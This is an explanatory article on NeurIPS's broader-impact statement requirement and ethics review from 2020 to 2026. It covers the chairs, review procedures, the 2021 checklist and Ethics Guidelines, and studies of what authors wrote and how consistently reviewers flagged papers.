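# Who designed and chaired NeurIPS's broader-impact and ethics review processes

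## Who was in charge of impact statements and ethics review in each year?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest yearly research meetings in machine learning. In 2020 its program chairs, Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, began to require a broader impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects and social consequences of the work. Hugo Larochelle, the general chair, had overall charge of that year's conference. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, chaired a pilot ethics review, in which people with relevant expertise gave an additional review to papers that had raised an ethical concern. In 2021 new program chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, replaced the required statement with a checklist of questions. Samy Bengio and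 Deborah Raji chaired ethics review that year, and a changing group of chairs has run it since.

Credit for the 2020 requirement goes to a group. The four program chairs and Larochelle all signed NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), which contains the rule. There are some hints that Ranzato led the program chairs. NeurIPS's committee page for that year lists Ranzato as "Program Chair" and the other three as "Program Co-chairs", and Larochelle (2020), in *NeurIPS Press GC Hugo Larochelle Press Statement*, left it to Ranzato to present the main program to journalists. But this doesn't show that Ranzato thought of the impact statement, and people who wrote about the rule soon afterwards didn't credit the idea to any one person. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, a survey of how researchers reacted, attributed it to "the NeurIPS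 program chairs". So did Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, even though Ranzato was a co-author.

Gabriel's role is also a little unclear. He had worked at DeepMind since 2017, according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, and his formal NeurIPS title in 2020 was "Ethics Advisor". His successors, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), used the word "chaired" for his part in the pilot in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Neither description shows whether he also worked on the impact statement.

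### How a paper gets from a reviewer to the program chairs

NeurIPS combines talks, tutorials and workshops, but its core is new research that has passed peer review. The scale is large. Larochelle counted more than 20,000 registered attendees in 2020, and authors submitted 9,122 papers in 2021. No small committee could read that many, so decisions pass through several layers. NeurIPS (2026) sets out the current version in its *Main Track Handbook*:

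1. Reviewers read a paper without knowing who wrote it. They rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6.
2. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, chases late or thin reviews and writes a first summary telling the authors which points matter most. After the authors reply, the area chair leads a discussion with the reviewers and recommends acceptance or rejection.
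3. A senior area chair, who looks after about ten area chairs, goes through those recommendations with them so that one area chair is not much harsher than another.
4. The program chairs discuss the proposed decisions with the senior area chairs and settle the final list.

The same ranks existed in 2020. That year, area chairs also identified papers that looked very likely to be rejected, and senior area chairs cross-checked their choices, so that reviewers didn't have to read those papers.

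Ethics review begins when a reviewer or area chair flags a paper for a possible ethical problem. The paper then goes to ethics reviewers, who write comments. The authors can respond, and the original reviewers and area chair take the exchange into account. In 2026, NeurIPS asks for a flag only where an expert opinion would help. A reviewer who is already certain of a serious breach, such as research on making autonomous weapons more lethal, should report it directly to the area chair.

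### What each post controls

Program chairs write the submission rules and make the final decisions. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote that they were busy with the call for papers and the design of the review process, months before any paper arrived. Because program chairs set the rules, four people could require a new section from every author in 2020, and four others could drop it a year later.

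The general chair (since 2022, a pair of general chairs) and the board of the foundation behind the conference are above them. In *Meet the Organizing Team Behind NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) explained how it filled this year's posts. The board appointed a senior program chair, Finale Doshi-Velez, who chose the other program chairs in discussion with the board. The general chairs, Lin and Razvan Pascanu, built the remaining teams from recommendations and an open call that drew hundreds of applications. They first found one experienced person for each team, who then helped them choose the rest. The board reviewed and advised on the choices before invitations went out. NeurIPS had no senior program chair in 2020, so it may have used a different process to choose the people who introduced the impact statement.

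The board can also initiate policy. In 2021 it gave Ranzato, by then the general chair, a mandate to form the committee that drafted the conference's Ethics Guidelines.

Ethics review chairs have a narrower job. They recruit and oversee the ethics reviewers and advise on the serious cases, but they cannot reject a paper. *NeurIPS 2023 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Poland, Chen and Mackey, 2023) states that only the program committee, made up of reviewers, area chairs and program chairs, can accept or reject papers. NeurIPS (2026) kept that rule in its latest call for ethics reviewers.

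Within the program committee, though, the final word on an ethics case has moved around:

- In 2021 the program chairs and ethics review chairs agreed that one paper needed more repair than its authors could manage before publication. The program chairs then made the decision to reject it.
- In 2022 the ethics review chairs judged four papers in the Datasets and Benchmarks track, a separate track for papers that present data or tests, to have severe problems. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance, which takes effect only if the authors make specified changes. As Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, reported, they left the decision to the chairs of that track.
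- In 2023 the conference assigned such rejections "exclusively" to area chairs, acting on ethics reviewers' recommendations, under NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023).
- In 2026 the power belongs to the program chairs, for use in extreme cases.

So an ethics review chair's influence depends on other people taking advice. This matters a lot for the rare paper that somebody thinks NeurIPS should not publish, but probably less in ordinary cases, where the usual outcome is a request to discuss a risk or document a dataset.

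### The chairs from 2020 to 2026

| Year | Ethics review chairs | Affiliation at the time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Iason Gabriel (as "Ethics Advisor") | DeepMind | Pilot ethics review, alongside the required impact statement |
| 2021 | Samy Bengio, Deborah Raji | None given on the organisers' page | Ethics review for every flagged paper; checklist and Ethics Guidelines |
| 2022 | Sasha Luccioni, Deborah Raji, Cherie Poland, William Isaac | Hugging Face; University of California, Berkeley; Complex Adaptive Systems Research and Virginia Tech; DeepMind | Draft Code of Ethics; list of withdrawn datasets |
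| 2023 | Jiahao Chen, Lester Mackey, Cherie Poland | Responsible AI LLC; Microsoft Research; Complex Adaptive Systems Research and Virginia Tech | Code of Ethics adopted |
| 2024 | Jiahao Chen, Himabindu Lakkaraju | New York City Office of Technology and Innovation; Harvard | Lakkaraju joined; Mackey and Poland left |
| 2025 | Jiahao Chen, Stephanie Hyland, Himabindu Lakkaraju | New York City Office of Technology and Innovation; Microsoft Research; Harvard | Hyland joined |
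| 2026 | Stephanie Hyland, Emanuel Moss | Microsoft Research; Intel | Moss joined; Chen and Lakkaraju left |

The names for 2021 match NeurIPS's *Organizers* page, and those for 2022 match its *2022 Organizing Committee* (2022). NeurIPS's *2023 Organizing Committee* (2023) lists the same three people who signed that year's call for ethics reviewers. The 2024 pair comes from NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee* page for that year. For 2025, NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee* and *Organizers* pages list the same names. The 2026 row comes from the call for ethics reviewers, which Hyland and Moss signed.

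The affiliations are less certain than the names, because NeurIPS appears to update old committee pages when people change jobs. Chen's affiliation on the 2023 call was Responsible AI LLC, a start-up Chen had founded, but the 2023 committee page now lists Chen at the New York City office. The 2022 committee page lists Raji at the University of Toronto, where Raji took an earlier degree, although Raji had started a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. The other 2022 affiliations come only from that page and could also be wrong. The 2021 affiliations can be only partly filled in. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2019* (2019) lists Bengio at Google Research, and its *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2023* (2023) lists Bengio at Apple. Raji was at Mozilla in December 2020, before starting at Berkeley in 2021.

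Luccioni and colleagues described the first three years as a pilot, then a year of operating at scale, then a year spent on consistency. The change in 2021 was partly one of principle. Bengio and Raji sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, however weak it looked technically, whereas the pilot had been more selective. They therefore had to recruit more reviewers. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023) says that the 2023 work began with publication of the Code of Ethics, the conference's formal statement of ethical expectations. The entries for 2024 to 2026 are changes of personnel.

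### Who carried the work from one year to the next

NeurIPS replaced all its program chairs every year from 2020 to 2025, though some later returned in more senior posts. The chairs who wrote a rule and cared about it can therefore all be gone within a year, unless they take another role in the organisation.

Several organizers held more than one role. Ranzato helped require impact statements as a program chair in 2020, then led the work on the guidelines that followed as general chair in 2021. Gabriel ran the pilot before joining the guidelines committee, which based its draft on the guidance given to ethics reviewers in 2020. Beygelzimer served on the same committee while also a program chair, which connected the guidelines to the people writing the checklist.

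Raji has the longest run of posts directly concerned with ethics. In December 2020, Raji organised a NeurIPS workshop on the effects of AI research with Carolyn Ashurst, Rosie Campbell, Solon Barocas and Stuart Russell. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) presents the workshop as a response to two mechanisms introduced that year, the impact statement and the ethical criteria for reviewers. The workshop's program included both the outgoing and incoming leaders of ethics review. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research Workshop at NeurIPS 2020*, the recordings published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, shows Gabriel speaking on a panel about ethical oversight in peer review and Raji chairing another on harms from AI research.

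Raji then served on the guidelines committee, chaired ethics review in 2021 and 2022, and moderated the 2021 plenary discussion of AI ethics announced in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Plenary Panels* (NeurIPS, 2021). Bengio, Luccioni and Raji also chaired the committee behind the Code of Ethics. They thanked Gabriel, Ranzato, Beygelzimer and Isaac among the contributors in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*. For each year from 2020 to 2022, therefore, at least one person who helped run that year's process contributed to the Code.

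After that, continuity between years came mainly from the ethics review chairs. Every team since 2022 has kept at least one member from the year before: Raji, then Poland, then Chen, then both Chen and Lakkaraju, then Hyland. The 2026 general chairs made a practice of putting an experienced person on each team, and ethics review had already done something similar for four years.

Others moved into more senior roles. Mackey was a diversity and inclusion chair in 2020, an ethics review chair in 2023 and a general chair in 2024. Lin, one of the four program chairs in 2020, returned as senior program chair in 2025 and general chair in 2026. Bengio was still a full board member in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2025* (2025), and moved to the advisory board the following year. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board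 2026* (2026) lists Mackey, Larochelle, Lin and Ranzato as current board members. The last three were among the five people who signed the 2020 call for papers.

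## What did the 2020 chairs require, and why did researchers disagree about it?

The 2020 requirement probably grew out of a proposal that Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and eleven other computing researchers posted online in March 2018. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a reissue of the same text, criticizes computing papers for advertising a technology's benefits and leaving out its harms, which it compares to medical researchers reporting on a treatment without mentioning its side effects. It proposes that peer reviewers insist that papers and grant proposals consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and that authors support their claims with citations. Researchers who wanted to automate a common task, for example, would have to discuss the people who do it for a living. As a first test of what counts as "reasonable",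 it suggests that authors address any relevant harm that has already received significant media coverage.

Hecht and colleagues thought that conferences, including NeurIPS, should publish a paper even when its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good. They wanted the penalty to fall on the researcher's career instead, so that someone who kept choosing antisocial projects would find it harder to get a job or tenure. The NeurIPS chairs recommended this proposal to authors as guidance, but their own rules were stricter about harmful papers.

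### What authors had to write

In the call for papers, NeurIPS told authors to discuss both good and bad outcomes in the impact statement, which didn't count towards the limit of eight content pages.

In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2020) let authors write that a broader-impact discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. It supplied a sentence they could use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." It gave other authors an outline for describing a possible benefit, a possible harm and what might follow if the system failed.

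It was unclear at first when authors had to write the statements. Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat (2020) in February that they would appear only in the final versions of papers, so as not to compromise anonymous reviewing. But in its later FAQ, NeurIPS told authors to include the section "in the submission for review", and reviewers had to say whether it was adequate.

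It's unclear whether Littman misspoke or the chairs changed their minds. An apparent earlier copy of NeurIPS's call already gave the impact statement extra pages. But it put acknowledgements and funding disclosures on the same pages, and under the later rules those two belonged only in final versions. Littman may have confused the impact statement with the funding disclosure, which was also new that year.

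### Whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds

NeurIPS promised in the FAQ not to reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section, but it could still reject one for unethical research. The chairs wrote in the call that a submission could be rejected "regardless of scientific quality or contribution" if its methods, applications or data would "create or reinforce unfair bias", or if their primary purpose was to cause harm.

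The 2020 call for papers required an impact statement and also allowed NeurIPS to reject papers on ethical grounds. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, were therefore wrong to write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The rule on ethical rejection was in the call by 24 February 2020, when Ofer (2020) quoted it on the forum LessWrong, along with the impact requirement, in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reported that NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year.

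### How the pilot ethics review worked

Those four rejections came out of Iason Gabriel's pilot, which ran alongside ordinary reviewing:

1. Each reviewer answered two separate questions, set out in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020). One was whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work (yes, no or partially). The other was whether the submission raised ethical concerns. A reviewer who answered yes to the second explained why, but left the paper's score alone.
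2. The area chair considered the concern. It went further only if the area chair shared it.
3. Flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers, who had expertise in both ethics and machine learning.
4. The advisers assessed each paper. Littman had said in February that NeurIPS would accept such a paper only if this second assessment was positive.

Thirteen papers reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that their authors revise the broader impact section or remove problematic datasets. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) summarises these results from the program chairs' analysis of that year's reviewing. The advisers presumably cleared the remaining two papers.

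NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020, and the advisers saw thirteen, or about one in 700. That fraction doesn't measure how common ethical problems were, because the advisers never saw papers with weak technical reviews or papers whose area chair disagreed with the reviewer. Eleven of the thirteen faced rejection or compulsory changes.

The conditional acceptances also slightly weaken the promise in the FAQ. A poor impact section couldn't get a paper rejected on its own, but once someone flagged the paper, fixing that section could become a condition of publication.

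Under this arrangement, authors who knew more about the risks of their work than the reviewers did were slightly safer leaving them out. Jessica Hullman (2020) pointed out in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* that a reviewer might learn of an ethical problem only from a frank impact statement, and then flag the paper because of it. Hecht had advised NeurIPS reviewers to judge how rigorously authors disclosed their impacts, not the impacts themselves. That might have protected candid authors if the call hadn't also allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Hullman, a computer scientist who doesn't publish at NeurIPS, supported the general aim but couldn't work out what the organisers thought the statements were for. They might have valued reflection for its own sake, or wanted to help other people decide which technologies to pursue.

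### Who should think about harm?

Researchers began arguing about the requirement within days of the call. Roger Grosse, a faculty member at the Vector Institute, complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues", as VentureBeat reported. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, disagreed. Raji argued that companies turn machine-learning research into products so quickly that researchers ought to think about how people will use their work, and that forcing them to take the time would make them more reflective. Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog Tech Inquiry, similarly said in a December news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society that there was value "even in getting people to think about these things".

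Hecht and colleagues had already answered Grosse's worry. They expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even this would be an improvement, because papers almost never mentioned harm.

That answer works only if a bad statement does no damage, and Prunkl and colleagues gave reasons to doubt it. A statement that understates the risks can give readers a false sense of security. It can also lead researchers to think that a paragraph is enough to anticipate a technology's effects on society, which is hard even for social scientists who specialise in the subject. Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement to asking ethicists for a statement on which computational methods could implement fairness.

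Grosse also wanted to leave social impact to researchers who specialise in it, and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors should have to publish their own impact statements. Joe Redmon, co-creator of the object detection system YOLO, replied that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of what it might do to the world. He added that virtually no facial recognition research would get published if people took its broader impact seriously. Raji called Grosse's division of labour "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Raji thought people were "freaking out a little bit" because their education had given them no vocabulary for these questions.

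I think this exchange mixed two issues, responsibility and skill. Redmon and Raji make a good case that technical researchers are responsible for what they choose to work on. But that doesn't mean researchers can predict the consequences well, as the statement required.

Hecht and colleagues thought prediction was less of an obstacle than it seemed, because authors already make predictions when they advertise benefits, and some harms are easy to foresee, such as driverless vehicles putting drivers out of work. Their argument is convincing for applied research, but much less so for a general-purpose method that could be used in a very wide range of products. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, borrowed the phrase "failures of imagination" to describe what stops researchers from anticipating risks.

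The complaint about limited guidance was harder to dismiss. David Kristoffersson, commenting on Ofer's post, found the policy promising but thought it could fail if the chairs introduced it without guidance. Littman answered that norms for the statements weren't yet well established and would take shape over the next several conferences. In the meantime, outside researchers Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues offered authors unofficial suggestions in *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*.

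Some earlier evidence suggested that guidance matters. Prunkl and colleagues described an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects, none mentioned future effects on society, and most kept to minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, the applicants said they hadn't known which methods to use and felt "out of their depth". Those who examined the larger effects more closely had brought in specialists from other fields.

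Hecht joined Gabriel on the peer-review panel at the December 2020 workshop that Ashurst and colleagues organised. Partnership on AI lists the other panellists as Sarah Brown of the University of Rhode Island and Heather Douglas of Michigan State University. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft gave the keynote. The AI Broader Impacts Workshop (2020) called for examples of effective and ineffective ways to identify risks, and for case studies of AI research that had done harm. One paper presented there gave the first figures on how authors had responded to the requirement.

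### What authors did with the requirement

Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at Element AI, circulated an anonymous online questionnaire through email lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people replied, and 37 of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS. About 84% of the submitters wrote the broader-impact statement with their co-authors and no outside help, and the vast majority spent less than two hours on it. More than three quarters believed that the statements had no influence on decisions, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them.

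Some respondents resented the exercise. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Others found the thinking it required the most valuable part. Respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right way to frame the requirement by 56% to 44%, and 92% said that examples would have helped them most. But the respondents were fifty volunteers, and Abuhamad and Rheault didn't compare them with NeurIPS authors as a whole, so the survey is weak evidence of how common these attitudes were.

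Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements and sorted the contents by theme, including which consequences authors discussed, how specific and certain they were, and what remedies they recommended. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, quote their main counts: bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, and the environment and interpretability in 10% each. Only 6% discussed labour, even though job losses from automation were one of the main examples in the 2018 proposal. Some authors didn't mention any negative consequences, or said there were none.

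Ashurst and colleagues then collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the published proceedings. The average length was 169 words, about one short paragraph, and the median was 138. The shortest statements consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest ran to 4,337 words and belonged to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model. Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 papers, or 10%, as having opted out. The subject of a paper made a large difference:

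| Primary subject area | Share opting out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

To get these figures, they treated every statement longer than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand, 74 of which were hard to classify. They took the 90% who wrote something as a sign that most authors had reflected on their work. This is a bit generous, since the section was compulsory and an author can write 61 words without reflecting. The theory papers are better evidence, because three quarters of their authors wrote a statement even though NeurIPS had told them they could decline.

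The statements also emphasized positives more than negatives. On average, each contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative", and words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by about two to one. Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude proxy. For example, an author who says that a method could help hospitals describes a benefit without using any of the listed words. But the counts agree with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading statements, so the statements probably did favor positives.

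Authors had little reason to write better statements, because NeurIPS set no quality standard and offered no reward for good ones. Some may also have confused the section with the "broader impacts" part of a grant application, where applicants are usually invited to promote their work. Employers may also have influenced the statements. Google had at least one author on 13% of the papers, and about a third of papers had both academic and industry authors.

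The GPT-3 paper shows how much a team could do with unlimited space. It discusses misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the team worked mainly on this analysis. But a team with people assigned to such work might well have published the analysis without being required to.

Prunkl and colleagues had said that a requirement like this could help researchers spot harms earlier and reflect more on their own work, lead other people to act on the warnings, and show where the field agreed about risks. Besides trivialisation and false security, they worried that it might produce poor statements, make authors resentful, polarise the field and suggest that ethics is a formality to complete at the end. They thought it could succeed only with a substantial effort on guidance and incentives, and proposed prizes for good statements and more outside experts in reviewing. Ashurst and colleagues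 checked the 2020 statements for these benefits and risks, and found some evidence of reflection and shared concerns, but also of poor quality and trivialisation. Resentment and polarisation are hard to detect from the statements alone.

None of these studies shows whether anyone did different research because of the requirement. Abuhamad and Rheault relied on self-reports. Ashurst and colleagues had only the final versions of accepted papers, which authors could revise after review, and no comparable statements from earlier years. The requirement's timing also limited what it could change, because NeurIPS asked about broader impacts after the work was finished, whereas human-subjects review boards and funders normally see a project before it starts. The requirement could still have influenced an author's choice of next project, but finding that out would mean following the same researchers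 for several years.

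## What did the 2021 chairs put in place of the required statement?

A paper checklist replaced the impact statement and covered harm to society, reproducibility, and research ethics. NeurIPS also published its Ethics Guidelines in 2021, and ethics review became much larger than the 2020 pilot.

### Why the chairs changed the rule

When Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced the checklist, they explained that they had read authors' answers to a survey about the 2020 conference, listened to the December 2020 workshop on broader impacts, looked at similar efforts in other fields and talked to researchers. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it.

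They gave no figures from the survey, so it's unclear how many authors wanted either. But the wish for guidance fits Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, in which nearly all respondents wanted examples.

The chairs also wanted authors to think about these matters earlier, so they put the checklist in the paper template, where authors would see the questions while writing.

### What was on the checklist

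The original checklist had 18 questions in five groups. The 2021 program chairs reprinted it, with their answers, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), their paper on an experiment they ran in 2021.

- All authors stated whether their main claims matched what the paper contributed, whether they had described its limitations and discussed potential negative societal impacts, and whether they had read the Ethics Guidelines and followed them.
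- Authors of theoretical results stated whether they had given all their assumptions and complete proofs.
- Authors who ran experiments answered questions about code and data, training details, error bars and computing resources.
- Authors who used or released data, code or models answered questions about credit, licences, consent, and personal or offensive content.
- Authors who used crowdworkers or studied human subjects answered questions about the instructions they gave, the risks to participants, approval by an institutional review board (IRB, a committee that vets research on people) and pay.

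Broader impact had a required section of its own in 2020 but became one question out of 18 in 2021, although several others also concerned ethics. The chairs took some of the wording from other documents, including NeurIPS's own reproducibility checklist, the ethics questions of a language-processing conference, and guidance from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, on negative impacts. They then tested the questions on volunteers.

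Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a", and could add a short justification and point to the relevant part of the paper. The chairs generally preferred "yes", but promised that "no" would not in itself be grounds for rejection. They also told reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms. This partly addressed Hullman's worry about the risks of being candid, although a reviewer could still flag a paper for something its authors had admitted.

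| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate section | Required | Optional; authors could discuss impacts anywhere in the paper |
| Page limit | Eight content pages, with the statement not counted | Nine content pages, with the discussion counted |
| Effects to discuss | Positive and negative | Potential negative effects |
| Ways to decline | "Not applicable", for theoretical or very general work | "No" or "n/a" on the checklist |

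The change to the page limit probably mattered more than it seems. In 2020, authors could write a longer impact statement without losing space for technical work, but in 2021 every sentence about harm took some of that space unless they moved it to the supplementary material, which NeurIPS (2021) allowed in its FAQ "if appropriate". The chairs added the ninth page to make room for these discussions but didn't require authors to use it for that purpose.

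### What authors wrote once they had a choice

Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found discussions in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In 2020, when the section was compulsory, 90% of papers had contained more than an opt-out. To check their search, the researchers read twelve of the papers it had passed over and found no discussion of impact. But even if a fifth of the passed-over papers did discuss impact, a sample of twelve would include none of them about 7% of the time. The true share could therefore be well above a third, though it was still far below the 2020 figure.

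The median discussion in the main body of a paper was 113 words long, somewhat shorter than the median statement of 2020, even though authors had chosen to write the discussions and had been required to write the statements. The page limit may explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues then closely read a random sample of 231 discussions. Only 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in five (2.2%) the authors had put one into practice. In one of those five, the authors were worried about the energy needed to train large models and offered an algorithm that needed much less computation. The chairs had asked about negative effects, but 36% of the discussions covered positive effects, either alongside negative ones or alone.

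Many authors placed the harm outside their control. Some wrote about malicious users (14%), and others left the problem to practitioners or future research. One paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, said that clustering in general had problems with fairness and privacy but that the paper's own work added no new ones. Liu and colleagues worried that writing such statements could strengthen researchers' belief that they aren't responsible for the consequences. They had no evidence of what researchers believed before and after writing the statements, so this is a conjecture. They also accepted that authors sometimes can't foresee or prevent a harm.

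The checklist did better on the narrower matter of crowdworker pay. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) tracks what NeurIPS authors disclosed about the crowdworkers they used. The share of these papers that disclosed payment rose from 12% in 2020 (4 of 34) to 54% in 2021 (26 of 48). The checklist also covered IRB review, but the share that mentioned it rose only from 18% to 19%. One possible reason is that authors can add a pay rate just before the deadline but can't get IRB approval for a study they have already finished.

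The evidence on reproducibility is less encouraging. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compares documentation trends before and after conferences introduced reproducibility checklists. Documentation was mostly already improving each year, and the checklists didn't systematically speed this up. Descriptions of hardware were the exception, particularly at NeurIPS. But the analysis uses NeurIPS's first reproducibility checklist, from 2019, as its dividing point, so it doesn't isolate the effect of what the 2021 chairs added.

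### Who wrote the Ethics Guidelines, and what they covered

In 2020 NeurIPS didn't publish the guidance it gave ethics reviewers. Authors had only a sentence or two in the call for papers about what might get a paper rejected. Prunkl and colleagues, among others, asked for more structure and transparency.

The committee that Ranzato formed for the board then wrote public guidelines. According to Bengio and colleagues, its members included three researchers in AI ethics (Kate Crawford, Iason Gabriel and Deborah Raji), two legal scholars (Jeanne Fromer and Amanda Levendowski) and two machine-learning researchers (Alina Beygelzimer and Samy Bengio). However, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which adapted the guidelines for its own use, lists Beygelzimer in its credits only among the program chairs who gave support and feedback.

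The guidelines have two parts. One is about what a piece of research might do to society. In TMLR's adaptation, authors consider whether their methods or applications could:

- injure living beings, for example as part of a weapon;
- cause accidents or open security holes;
- violate human rights;
- damage people's livelihoods, including through automation;
- extend harmful surveillance;
- seriously harm the environment;
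- deceive people in harmful ways.

The other part covers how researchers conduct the work, especially how they handle data about people. Authors consider whether the data identify individuals, whether those people consented, whether the data encode bias, and whether a dataset's creators have since withdrawn it.

TMLR's version also has a useful test for research with a troubling application. If the application is incidental, authors should replace it with a harmless one, such as classifying birds instead of classifying people by ethnicity. If the application is the whole point, as with reconstructing a face from a recording of someone's voice, authors should ask whether the merits outweigh the harm. This is more specific than a general request to discuss consequences, but authors still have to make that difficult judgment themselves.

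### How the 2021 ethics review worked

Bengio and Raji recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning. Bengio and colleagues described the process afterwards:

1. A reviewer who saw a possible ethical problem ticked a box on the review form and chose the kinds of expertise needed to judge it.
2. An algorithm matched each flagged paper with two suitable ethics reviewers, while trying to keep anyone from getting too many papers. The average load was four or five.
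3. The ethics reviewers joined the discussion of the paper. They couldn't start until the ordinary reviews were in, so authors could see that someone had flagged their paper before they could read why an ethics reviewer thought it mattered.
4. The few serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and program chairs, who consulted the ethics reviewers about what the authors should change.

Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. (Bengio and colleagues also give the number flagged as 264.) Of these, 202 received two ethics reviews and 48 received one, leaving about 14 with none.

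NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight appeared at the conference. It rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds. The Datasets and Benchmarks track, which joined the process late, had ten papers go to ethics review and rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

In its 2021 call for papers, NeurIPS reserved ethical rejections for the program chairs, "in extreme cases".

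### Did reviewers agree about which papers had a problem?

They often didn't. Among the 202 papers with two ethics reviews, at least one ethics reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61%. In 42% of those cases the other reviewer did see one. Bengio and colleagues didn't state the overall rate of agreement, but it can be calculated:

- Split verdicts: 61% × 42% ≈ 26%, or about 52 papers.
- Both saw no issue: 61% × 58% ≈ 35%, or about 71 papers.
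- Both saw an issue: the remaining 39%, or about 79 papers.

The two ethics reviewers agreed on about 74% of the papers. Overall, they reported "no issue" a little under half the time. Two people guessing at random at that rate would agree on about 50% of the papers, so the reviewers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

Ethics reviewers were also asked whether authors had acknowledged the issue, and their answers are hard to interpret. For 82% of the 202 papers, at least one ethics reviewer indicated that the authors hadn't. But both reviewers had found no issue in about 35% of the papers, so for at least 17%, a reviewer must have indicated that the authors hadn't acknowledged an issue that neither reviewer had found. Some reviewers may have understood the form differently from others.

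The flags were much less consistent than the ethics reviews. To measure how much luck affects decisions, the program chairs had two independent committees review each of 882 submissions that year. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced about 0.6 shared flags, so the flags carried some information, but a paper that one committee flagged had only about a 13% chance of a flag from the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* reports that about half of the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS ran the reviewing again. By that standard, luck affected whether a paper went to ethics review even more than whether it was accepted.

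Some of the flags were mistakes. Reviewers flagged papers they disliked, for example because the authors had presented their results poorly. They also flagged suspected plagiarism, which should have gone to the program chairs. The organisers were partly to blame for that error, because they had wrongly listed plagiarism on the form as an example of an ethical issue. Reviewers flagged 47 papers under that heading, more than for bias and discrimination.

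The chairs worried more about missed papers, because nobody can count them directly. Late in the process, they searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn, such as Tiny Images, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. The searches found papers that reviewers should have flagged but hadn't. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs run these searches systematically and give reviewers better guidance. Keyword searches work well for named datasets but probably miss harmful uses that a paper doesn't mention.

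### What ethics reviewers asked authors to change

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. About 70% raised matters of judgment, such as bias, privacy, surveillance or dubious datasets. About 22% raised matters of policy, such as missing details about IRB approval or no discussion of negative impacts.

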